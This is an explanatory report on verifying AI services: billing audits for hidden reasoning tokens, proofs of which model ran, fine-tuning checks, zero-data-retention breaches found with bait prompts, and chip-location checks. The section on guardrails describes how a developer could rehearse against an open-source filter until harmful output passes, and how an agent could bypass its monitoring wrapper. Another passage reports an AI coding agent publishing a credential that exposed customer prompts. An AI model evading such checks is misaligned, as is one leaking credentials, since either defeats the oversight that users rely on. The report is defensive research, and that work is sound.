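Sun and colleagues designed CoIn to check hidden tokens without revealing them. The provider uses software chosen by the auditor to convert each token into a numerical fingerprint, then combines the hashes of all the fingerprints into a single hash and gives it to the auditor. The provider can't change the list of fingerprints after that. The auditor asks for a few randomly chosen fingerprints and checks that they belong to the list, so the provider can't simply report a higher number of tokens. Because the provider could fill the list with junk, CoIn also scores how closely sampled pieces of reasoning relate to the surrounding text and to the final answer. Sun and colleagues reported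 detection rates of up to 94.7%, but the rate fell to 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens were fake.

The scoring was easy to beat. Hoque and colleagues repeated blocks of the model's real reasoning, and the copies scored as well as the originals. Random repetition inflated the count by 550% on average. When they assumed an auditor who rejects exact duplicates, they added a few tokens to each copy and still inflated the count by 537%. Repeating the whole reasoning many times inflated it by 1,469%, which would turn a $100 bill into one for about $1,569. The 50% padding in the hospital example is far smaller. A hash commitment stops the provider from changing its list later, but it is not evidence that the model generated what is on the list.

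PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, predicts how much reasoning a question and its answer should have needed, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. The provider writes the answer and supplies the predictor's training data, so it can influence the prediction through either. Hoque and colleagues raised the predictions by 30% just by rewriting answers in a longer style. After they planted a trigger phrase in some of the training data, predictions for answers that began with that phrase were 247% higher on average.

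Stronger evidence has to come from the computation itself. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get it without a TEE. The provider commits to its model in advance and, for every answer, to the scores used to pick each token. The auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's, then demands cryptographic proof of how far those scores are from the ones the committed model should produce. Invented tokens cause much larger differences than rounding does. The proofs take a lot of computation, but the provider needs to produce very few of them, and the service's throughput falls by less than 1%.

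If the provider cheats on a share *α* of requests and one audit exposes a false answer with probability *d*, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of detection is:

*N* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *αd*)

With *α* = 10% and *d* = 1%, that is about 3,000 test questions, however many requests the service handles. Catching a provider that pads every answer would take only about 300. But if the provider pads only the hospital's answers, an auditor posing as another customer will find nothing, so the test questions would have to go through the hospital's own account.

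A TEE can cover every request instead of a sample if the whole model runs inside it. Hoque and colleagues point out that a separate counter is not enough for hidden reasoning, because the provider could feed it made-up text and get a valid receipt. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for running a model in the H100's confidential mode. They also note that Google and Amazon run models on their own chips, which would need an expensive redesign to adopt GPU TEEs.

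None of these methods catches a provider that makes its model reason for longer than necessary, since the model does generate the extra tokens. This is Sekar and Maniatis's second concern, whether the use was justified. The customer's best protection is probably a spending limit.

### Bills that pass through several companies

The 5,000 double charges are a different kind of error because every receipt behind them may be genuine. They are more likely when software makes many calls to AI models on a customer's behalf and a broker chooses which provider handles each one. Suppose one call costs $3 and another $1. A broker can list the $3 receipt twice, leave out the $1 receipt, and charge $6 instead of $4. Each listed receipt has a valid signature, and the amounts add up to the $6 charged.

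Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, built a system called TokenProv to catch this. The customer first signs an authorisation that sets the permitted models, the number of calls and the maximum spend. Whenever a call passes from one company to the next, both sign for it. The auditor then requires exactly one receipt for each call that a provider accepted, recalculates each charge at the price fixed beforehand, and compares the total with the bill. The auditor would reject the hospital's duplicates because they repeat a call's identifier. In the broker's case, the provider can give the auditor its signed record of the missing $1 call.

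With ordinary signed receipts, TokenProv added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput stayed between 94.4% and 107.4% of normal. These receipts establish what the provider charged for, but the provider still counts the tokens. To verify the counts, TokenProv needs either a TEE or a cryptographic proof. The provider can postpone generating the proof until somebody asks for an audit. In a separate test of eight calls, this cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to less than 9 milliseconds.

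The audit covers only calls for which someone produces signed records. If the broker and the provider both hide a call, they can't bill for it without failing the audit, so the customer doesn't pay for it. But the call may still have sent the customer's data to a company the customer never approved.

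## Proving which model or program ran

An accurate token count is of little use to the hospital if a cheaper model wrote the answers. A provider that charges for a large model can save money by serving a smaller one, or by storing the same model's weights as shorter, less precise numbers (quantisation). Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list both among the deviations that are hard for customers to detect from outside. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that, even with an honest provider, a routing service may secretly swap the model to cut costs, or an attacker may alter the answers on their way to the customer. It adds that good answers are not reliable evidence of which model wrote them.

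The hospital wants evidence that these weights, run by this code with these settings on this question, produced this answer. Write *W* for the weights, *C* for the code, *S* for the settings, *x* for the question and *y* for the answer. The claim is then:

*y* = *C*(*W*, *S*, *x*)

The settings include the numerical precision, the rule for choosing each token and any standing instructions the provider puts before the question. If the evidence leaves out any of the five items, someone could change that item undetected.

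Ordinary records of AI use don't show which model weights produced a response. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts AI models for businesses, logs calls only if the customer switches logging on. Even then, the log is evidence only that a call took place.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What a passed check establishes | Extra computing | Whom or what the buyer trusts |
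|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A known program loaded known weights and gave this answer | About 20% on an H100 | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights and the declared calculation give this answer | 70–95 times the cost of the answer, in a system from November 2026 | Cryptography and the proof software |
| Repeated execution | A second run agrees with the answer, within rounding | About 1% to check a finished answer, 100% to generate it again | One honest checker who has the weights |
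| Statistical fingerprint | The internal values match the advertised model's | A fraction of the original cost | A checker who has the weights, and a tolerance for rounding |

**Attestation** normally covers what a machine loaded at start-up. To extend it to a single answer, the attested program hashes the weights as it loads them, later hashes the question and the answer, and passes the hashes to the chip. The chip signs them together with the program's fingerprint but doesn't check them, so the hospital has to read the program, or trust someone who has, to know that it calculates the hashes correctly.

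Some companies already sell private inference, in which the model runs inside a TEE so that the operator can't read the prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how customers of these companies can check the program. The provider publishes its source code and the reference values for its attestation reports. Public logs keep old reports, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day. Because the report comes from the machine that runs the model, the check is useful even when the customer bought access through a reseller.

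With a **zero-knowledge proof**, the hospital doesn't need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the declared calculation with the committed weights produces that answer.

A language model's work is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The main proof tool for large models is the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of 268 million terms (2²⁸) takes 28 rounds. In each round, the provider sends a simple polynomial, and the verifier replies with a random number that determines what the provider must answer next. A provider that started from a false total would almost certainly contradict itself along the way.

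Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds, but making one takes far longer. The provider has to repeat the model's calculation in a form of exact arithmetic poorly suited to AI chips, and commit to the intermediate values as well as the weights. When Xia and colleagues ran a public version of zkLLM, a prover from 2024, it took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token prompt, 249 times as long as running the layer itself.

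Provers improved a great deal in 2026. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the first efficient system to cover whole answers. Running on an ordinary server, the system proved 86 tokens a minute for the version of Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters. In August, according to noze, the start-up Attestable reached 53 tokens a second on one H100 with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Attestable has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't examine its security claims.

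Anthropic published FlashProve as open source on 2 November. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size overstates the computation needed for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70–95 times.

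The hospital's correct bill for June was for 500 million output tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 1,260 hours to prove them all, so two could keep up. Few customers would pay to prove every answer, but proving a random sample would be enough, as in the audits of hidden tokens. Proving 1% of the answers would take 0.7–0.95 times as much computing as generating all of them, which is affordable for important work.

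A valid proof can still mislead in two ways. Many provers convert the model's numbers to integers, so the proof covers the converted model and applies to the provider's outputs only if the provider serves that version too. The proof software may also have errors. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for their tests, a proof still passed after someone changed only the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim being proved.

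**Repeated execution** takes much less computation, provided that the checker has the model's weights. A model generates its answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all of it in one pass. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this to check answers with about 1% of the computation needed to generate them, assuming that at least one verifier is honest. Xia and colleagues describe another variant, in which several providers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement.

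Checking **statistical fingerprints** also requires a second party with the weights. In *TOPLOC*, the provider records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another provider can recalculate them later, with a fraction of the original computation, to check whether somebody changed the model or prompt. Rounding makes the match approximate, so a small enough change might go undetected.

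If the hospital uses an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the last two methods are probably good enough. The developer of a closed model won't give the weights to an outsider, so the remaining options are attestation, a proof, or a re-run inside a TEE.

### Connecting a file of weights to a tested model

Even the best of this evidence shows only that an answer came from a particular file of weights. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses "hollow" weights that make the model behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider ran the weights it committed to. A customer of an open model can defeat the attack by calculating the commitment from the published weights. With a closed model, the hospital would know that the same file answered every question, but it would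 have to trust the developer that this file was the advertised model.

An auditor could test the file and publish the result with the file's hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Both encrypt their material and send it to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE loads it, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and attaches a signed record to each answer.

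Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, asking 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Nitro doesn't extend to GPUs, so the model ran on a CPU at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12. (The 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares an ordinary CPU, without the TEE, with the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPU TEEs to cost about five times as much as normal use. The customer also has to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the cloud.

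Saving memory required reducing the model's weights to four bits. The four-bit model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 58.9%. The design lets a developer deploy the 16-bit model and present the audit of the four-bit model as an approximation, with an attestation that the four-bit model was made from the 16-bit one. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason to audit the version that customers use.

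In a later trial, described in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts that Google was not allowed to see. Secrecy matters because test questions often end up in training data, which raises scores. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

The prompts came from a reserved part of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. The model ran in Google's cloud on one H100 in confidential mode. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. In an earlier trial in 2024, the UK's institute and Anthropic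 had used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of data.

Each side has to approve the code before it runs, which is difficult if the code is secret too. Under the full design, a developer can redact parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google found it too much work to rewrite Gemini's software that way, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. AVERI therefore had to trust Google for part of the protection that was meant to stop Google from reading its prompts. The prompts were still better protected than they would have been in Gemini's normal service, where Google could have read them directly.

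Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. That is much lower than the 20% in the table. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does. To show that the result applies to the service customers use, Google would also have to attest the public version of the model and show that its weights have the same hash.

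### Checking a fine-tuning job

Suppose the hospital pays a provider to fine-tune a closed model (train it further) on the hospital's own examples. The provider could skip half the training and return a model that seems plausible. The hospital can't repeat the training because it isn't allowed to have the weights.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that uses the same partial re-running as compute accounting, but inside a TEE on the provider's side. Training runs at normal speed on ordinary accelerators. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and sends hashes of the values at the edges of each block to the hospital. After training, the TEE re-runs blocks that the hospital picks at random. A block is small enough to fit in a CPU's TEE even if the whole model is too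 large.

Recording made training 11–36% slower for the two language models tested, which had 8 and 14 billion parameters. The provider had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block of the larger model took 30 seconds to two minutes, depending on the block's size.

The chance of detection depends on how much of the work the provider falsified. These figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model:

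| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaced the whole model during one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Altered 10% of the parameters during one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE defends well against a provider that cheats to save money, since cheating only pays if the provider skips a lot of work. It is much weaker against sabotage, which may need only one small change. A hospital worried about sabotage can check every block.

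AFTUNE can also check single answers, but it needs more precise numbers than many services use. In a common 16-bit format, rounding differences between honest runs were about as large as some changes that would alter the answer. The researchers doubt that a provider could work out such a change while the customer waits, but they still recommend 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory. All of these checks start from a hash of the original model that the provider itself publishes, so the hospital's checks would still pass if that hash came from the wrong model.

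### When the program is a safeguard

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching the web or sending messages. Their developers often advertise a guardrail, a separate check that blocks harmful requests or answers. Users can't see whether the guardrail is switched on, and a developer may want to keep the rest of the agent secret.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail inside a TEE, in a wrapper program that all the agent's messages must pass through. The TEE measures the wrapper and guardrail before loading the private agent. For each answer, it signs the wrapper's fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer so that the user can check them.

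The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. The check caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed report and 100 to the answer. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the smallest one that could run the agent without a TEE. That is still little enough that a developer who wants users' trust might well pay it.

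A valid report shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can be wrong. In the team's tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so the other 46% would have passed with a valid signature. A filter for harmful content may also pass a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can also practise against a private copy until a harmful answer gets through, then serve that answer with a proof attached. The agent itself isn't measured, and if it can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the wrapper. The researchers suggest allowing only text instructions in the unmeasured part, and they say developers shouldn't advertise the system as proof of safety.

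The prototype also brings back the hospital's original problem, because Llama Guard did not run inside the TEE. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies. The signed report covers the code that made the call, but users have to trust that OpenRouter and the company it passed the request to ran Llama Guard and not something cheaper. Running the guardrail model in an attested GPU would close this gap but cost more.

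### Evidence for appeals and regulators

A funding agency that uses AI to help score grant applications has to keep its scoring rules secret, or applicants will tailor their applications to them. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the approved model and rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that the agency publish hashes of the model, the rules and the instructions in advance. For each application, a TEE would then sign a record containing hashes of the original file, the text given to the model, and the output. An appeals board could check the record without seeing the rules.

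The text the model reads differs from the original file because software first removes any instructions that applicants have hidden in the document, for example in white letters on a white page. The design puts this software outside the TEE, so the board would have to repeat the cleaning to check that it removed nothing legitimate. The paper also favors having an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest. It includes no prototype or measurements. Even if the system worked perfectly, a model that was biased against small universities would pass every check, because the record contains no evidence on whether the scores were fair.

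Morrison (2025), in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, says that companies submitted test reports on medical products to US health regulators as PDFs, sometimes with screenshots pasted in, and that the regulators had little way to check that the tests had been done as described. Morrison worked in the federal government for 17 years before joining EQTY Lab, a start-up that sells a solution to this problem, so this account comes from someone with a commercial interest in it.

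EQTY Lab's product, Verifiable Compute, runs in the TEEs of Intel and NVIDIA chips. It signs a record of each step in an AI project, covering the data, the code, where it ran and who ran it. Each record includes hashes from earlier ones, so an auditor can trace a test score back to the model and its training data. Morrison's example was MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs images from brain scans. EQTY Lab says it verified the model's benchmark results without repeating the work or showing the data to an outside auditor, and that the records added 10% computing overhead.

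If the product works as Morrison describes, a regulator would have much better evidence than a screenshot. A company couldn't type a better score into the report, or test one version of a model and sell another, without breaking the chain of hashes. It could still run the test 20 times and submit only the best result, unless the regulator required a record of every run. It would still take medical judgement to decide whether the test suits the patients who will use the product.

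### Signed tests in scientific software

Research groups often write software that needs a GPU, but the online services that test each new version charge a lot for machines with GPUs, so many groups hardly test at all. *pytest-gpu-proof* (Plancher, 2026) offers a free tool. A developer runs the tests on a GPU in the lab, and the tool signs a record of the exact code, the list of tests, the results and the GPU that the computer reported. The online service then needs only a cheap machine to check the signature and confirm that the code hasn't changed since.

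Despite its name, the tool doesn't use hardware-backed attestation. It signs the result with the developer's ordinary SSH key, which programmers use to log in to other computers. Plancher writes that "a dishonest signer can sign anything". *GLASS* (2026), which introduces a robotics mathematics library that uses the tool, also warns that the receipts don't prove that the claimed GPU ran the tests.

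The signed record is probably enough for most labs. The usual failure is that someone changes the code and forgets to rerun the tests, which the record reveals at no extra cost. A journal or funder that suspected invented results would need the tests to run in a TEE with an attested GPU, or could rerun them itself, since the code is usually public.

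## Proving that customers' data was not kept

Even if the hospital's bill is correct and its answers come from the right model, the provider could have kept a copy of every patient record. Most AI services address this by contract. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts or answers after processing a request. The promise can have exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review.

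A contract lets the hospital sue if the provider breaks it, but the hospital first has to learn of the breach. Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that ZDR arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software follows it. He cites the software company Notion, which disclosed in a security incident notice that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment to ZDR. Without that incident, Notion's customers might never have known that their data had been kept.

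### Two million prompts with bait inside

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dragos of what happens to prompts after customers send them. Between July and November 2026, a team planted fake secrets in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services. The secrets included web links, passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, the team knew which prompt somebody had read, which model and route it had used, and whether it carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

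The team also traced the companies that each prompt passed through. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the prompts contained an image link, which revealed the address of any system that fetched it. Slightly faulty requests also made each router return the next router's error message. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. Every company on a route can read the whole prompt, and one company's ZDR promise doesn't bind the others.

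Attackers were stealing data from at least three providers, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests with keys before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried the ZDR flag, which Moore says doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

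The three providers may have kept their promises despite these thefts, because a thief can copy prompts as they arrive even if the provider deletes every one on time. The result is the same for the hospital, so it has good reason to want more than a promise about storage.

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers had switched on logging and were reading what customers sent. One person, apparently at home in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' server. Another company was quietly forwarding some of its customers' traffic to the same marketplace.

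Prompts that a provider keeps for an ordinary reason can leak too. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI, which runs open models for customers, had collected samples of prompts to test software. An AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the private store of samples. Somebody downloaded the samples, which included five pieces of bait that researchers had planted.

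Three breached providers is a minimum, since this kind of test detects a copied prompt only when somebody uses the secret in it. If a thief copies a share *p* of prompts and tries each stolen key with probability *u*, the chance that *N* baited prompts expose the theft is:

1 − (1 − *pu*)^*N*

A thief who copied one prompt in 10,000 and tried all the keys in those prompts would have a 95% chance of being caught after about 30,000 baited prompts. But if a provider stores prompts and never uses the secrets in them, *u* is zero and no number of baited prompts will reveal the storage, so this test can disprove a ZDR promise but can't confirm one.

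### What MiniMax admitted and what OpenRouter did

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI developer's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". This also happened when the team reached the models through American hosting companies. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that Dragos identified the developer as MiniMax and that the visits came two to three days after the prompts, which means that some system must have stored the links until then.

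MiniMax published an explanation on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, kept them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax said it had since deleted the links, switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

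That explains the automatic visits but not how somebody came to post one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that the full prompt had been stored, but the link could also have come from MiniMax's log of links. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu post.

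OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) said the company had removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also took ZDR status away from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model). Dragos had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company didn't name the three providers, but Miller, citing a post on X, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

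An endpoint that lost its ZDR status now needs "appropriate assurances and validation" to regain it. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's bait for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. The company evidently no longer thinks a provider's word is enough for a ZDR label. However, it doesn't ask for attestation in its announcement, and the checks it describes can expose violations but can't prove that a provider keeps no data. By default, OpenRouter still allows providers that may store data, so customers who want ZDR have to request it.

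The hospital could avoid the question by running a model on its own computers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

### How private inference works

Private inference offers the customer something to check before sending any data. It uses the attestation report described earlier, with one addition. When the program in the TEE starts, it creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the report. If *p* is that key, the signature becomes:

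*s* = Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *p*)

As before, *k* is the chip's signing key, *m* the fingerprints and *n* the verifier's random number. Without *p* in the signed report, a provider could show a genuine report and then hand the customer a different key, one that its own staff could use to read the prompts. In simplified form, a request then goes through five steps:

1. The hospital's software asks for a report and checks the signature, the random number and the fingerprints. It compares the fingerprints with those of source code that the provider has published.
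2. It encrypts the question with *p*, and includes a public key of its own for the answer.
3. The provider's front end, and any reseller in between, pass on the encrypted question without being able to read it.
4. A small program inside the TEE decrypts the question and hands it to the program that runs the model on the GPU.
5. The TEE encrypts the answer with the hospital's key and sends it back. The software should then discard the question, the answer and its working data.

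This would have stopped several of the leaks that Dragos found. Attackers copying traffic at the provider's entrance would have got only encrypted text, and so would a marketplace seller who logged requests outside the TEE. The MiniMax case is less clear, because it depends on where the link scanner runs. A scanner outside the TEE can't read the links. A scanner that is part of the approved program will pass attestation, and the customer is then protected only if somebody reads the published code and objects.

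The same goes for an approved program that copies prompts to an outside log. Kang and his colleagues have begun to prove mathematically that particular programs can't do this, but most customers still depend on people reading the code. A model also keeps intermediate values in memory while it generates an answer, and if the software reuses that memory improperly, traces of one patient's record could affect another customer's answer.

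Venice, a company that resells private inference, had a flaw in how it encrypted answers. According to Miller, the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. An insider or intruder at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers. An independent researcher reported the problem in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller.

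### Who offers it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, probably the most familiar example, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an Apple device. The device checks the server before sending anything. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses TEEs to run AI features such as summaries on messages that the company otherwise can't read. Outside auditors have reviewed Private Processing.

In both cases the app does the check automatically, so users don't have to do anything. But they have to trust the app to check properly, and the company that runs the service also writes the app. Apple also designs the chips in the servers, so its users can't rely on a separate chip maker as the hospital can. The evidence still makes cheating harder to hide if outsiders can inspect the servers' software and the app won't connect to servers running anything else.

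Smaller companies sell private inference to developers and businesses, mostly for open models. Phala sells only private inference. NEAR AI supplies it to other products, including the AI assistant in the Brave browser. Venice and Tinfoil also advertise it. These companies can use private inference to back up a promise of zero data retention (ZDR).

It is unclear whether anyone has read their published code carefully. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all rely on the same software, dstack, which is checked mostly by volunteers. The security firm zkSecurity audited dstack in 2025, but Miller says nobody has commissioned another professional audit, and he knows of no private inference provider that pays rewards for reporting security flaws in it.

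### The incidents at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026 both Phala and NEAR AI reported that attackers had broken in, for quite different reasons.

At Phala, the TEE hardware worked as designed, but the attacker could read customers' requests because the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, which turned off the TEE's protection. The attacker also had to get through other systems that the TEE was never meant to protect. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack, and adds that an open-source developer had previously reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in bypass mode.

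A seller can own the right chips, advertise private inference and still send requests to a machine where the protection is off. Customers have some defence against this if they insist on a valid report from the machine that will read the prompt. But someone who buys through OpenRouter normally sends OpenRouter a readable prompt, and has to rely on OpenRouter or the provider to check the report.

NEAR AI's protection was on when it was attacked. The attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, and reached it through another flaw in NEAR AI's own software. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could run code on one server and, on 8 November, could have observed requests being processed there, including confidential ones. A normal attestation report would not have warned customers, because it describes the software loaded at startup, and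 SGLang was part of the approved software.

The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat history, from 18 AI agents that were running outside the TEE. The TEE server kept less data, which limited the damage there even though the TEE didn't help. The attacker could have seen only the requests that server was processing during the break-in, and NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had accessed stored conversations from its chat service.

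NEAR AI had published its code, and Teemoon, a company that makes an app for using NEAR AI, had reviewed every version since July. In August it noted part of the problem, that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. NEAR AI has since fixed all its servers, but an old version with a known flaw still has a genuine fingerprint, so customers' software should also stop accepting that version.

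Phala lost its main source of traffic, OpenRouter, which had sent it roughly 40–75 billion tokens daily in the month before 11 November and sent none afterwards. This is good evidence that a provider can lose its business through a privacy failure. It is weaker evidence that customers are moving to private inference, since a company that sold only private inference was apparently among the three OpenRouter removed. Kang says the lack of verification holds back demand for AI services, but gives no figures. Better evidence would be customers paying more for attested services, or refusing to send data without a valid report.

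### OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers have a further difficulty, because watching for misuse can require keeping customers' requests. A customer might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each request may look harmless on its own, and a provider that has deleted the first can't see that together they suggest a planned attack.

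Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic responded in August 2026. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The data stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI's staff see the type of risk and its severity but not the conversation.

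With the second option, OpenAI keeps the data, and privacy depends on its staff being unable to read it. That may be enough for the hospital, but it isn't zero retention, so it needs different evidence. The hospital would want proof of who holds the keys and of what the automated software can send to OpenAI.

Both companies have also published papers on running models inside TEEs, and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

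## Proving where chips are

The hospital's provider also promised that the machine was in Frankfurt, but the machine's attestation reports would be equally valid if it were in Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling exported chips over mobile phone networks, notes that NVIDIA's attestation service doesn't cover location.

A GPS receiver is an unreliable way to prove where a chip is, because satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that researchers built a working attack for about $200. The study favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

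### How timing limits the distance

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts its clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km, there and back, so the distance *d* to the chip is:

*d* ≤ 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

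A signed reply within 5 milliseconds therefore puts the key within 500 km of the landmark. Anything that slows the reply, such as a busy router, makes the chip look farther away than it is. To make the chip look closer, a cheater would need a faster route than fibre, such as radio or laser links. A landmark can allow for those by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit from 500 km to 750 km. After some experiments with real networks, IAPS thought that more than half of honest chips might then fail.

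Signing can also take too long. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) measured about 50 milliseconds for an attestation from an Intel TEE on Google's cloud, which would add 5,000 km to the limit. An anonymous design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, avoids this delay by having the chip prove its identity before the timing starts. The landmark then times short messages, typically 20, over the secure connection and keeps the fastest result. Most GPUs can't run this exchange themselves, so a CPU relays their signed messages. The CPU must not get a copy of the GPU's key, or it could answer for the GPU from somewhere else.

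The limit applies to the key, so it applies to the chip only if the key is still inside it. Someone who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Osaka to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the chip in an enclosure that wipes the key if anyone tampers with it. Both ideas are at an early stage.

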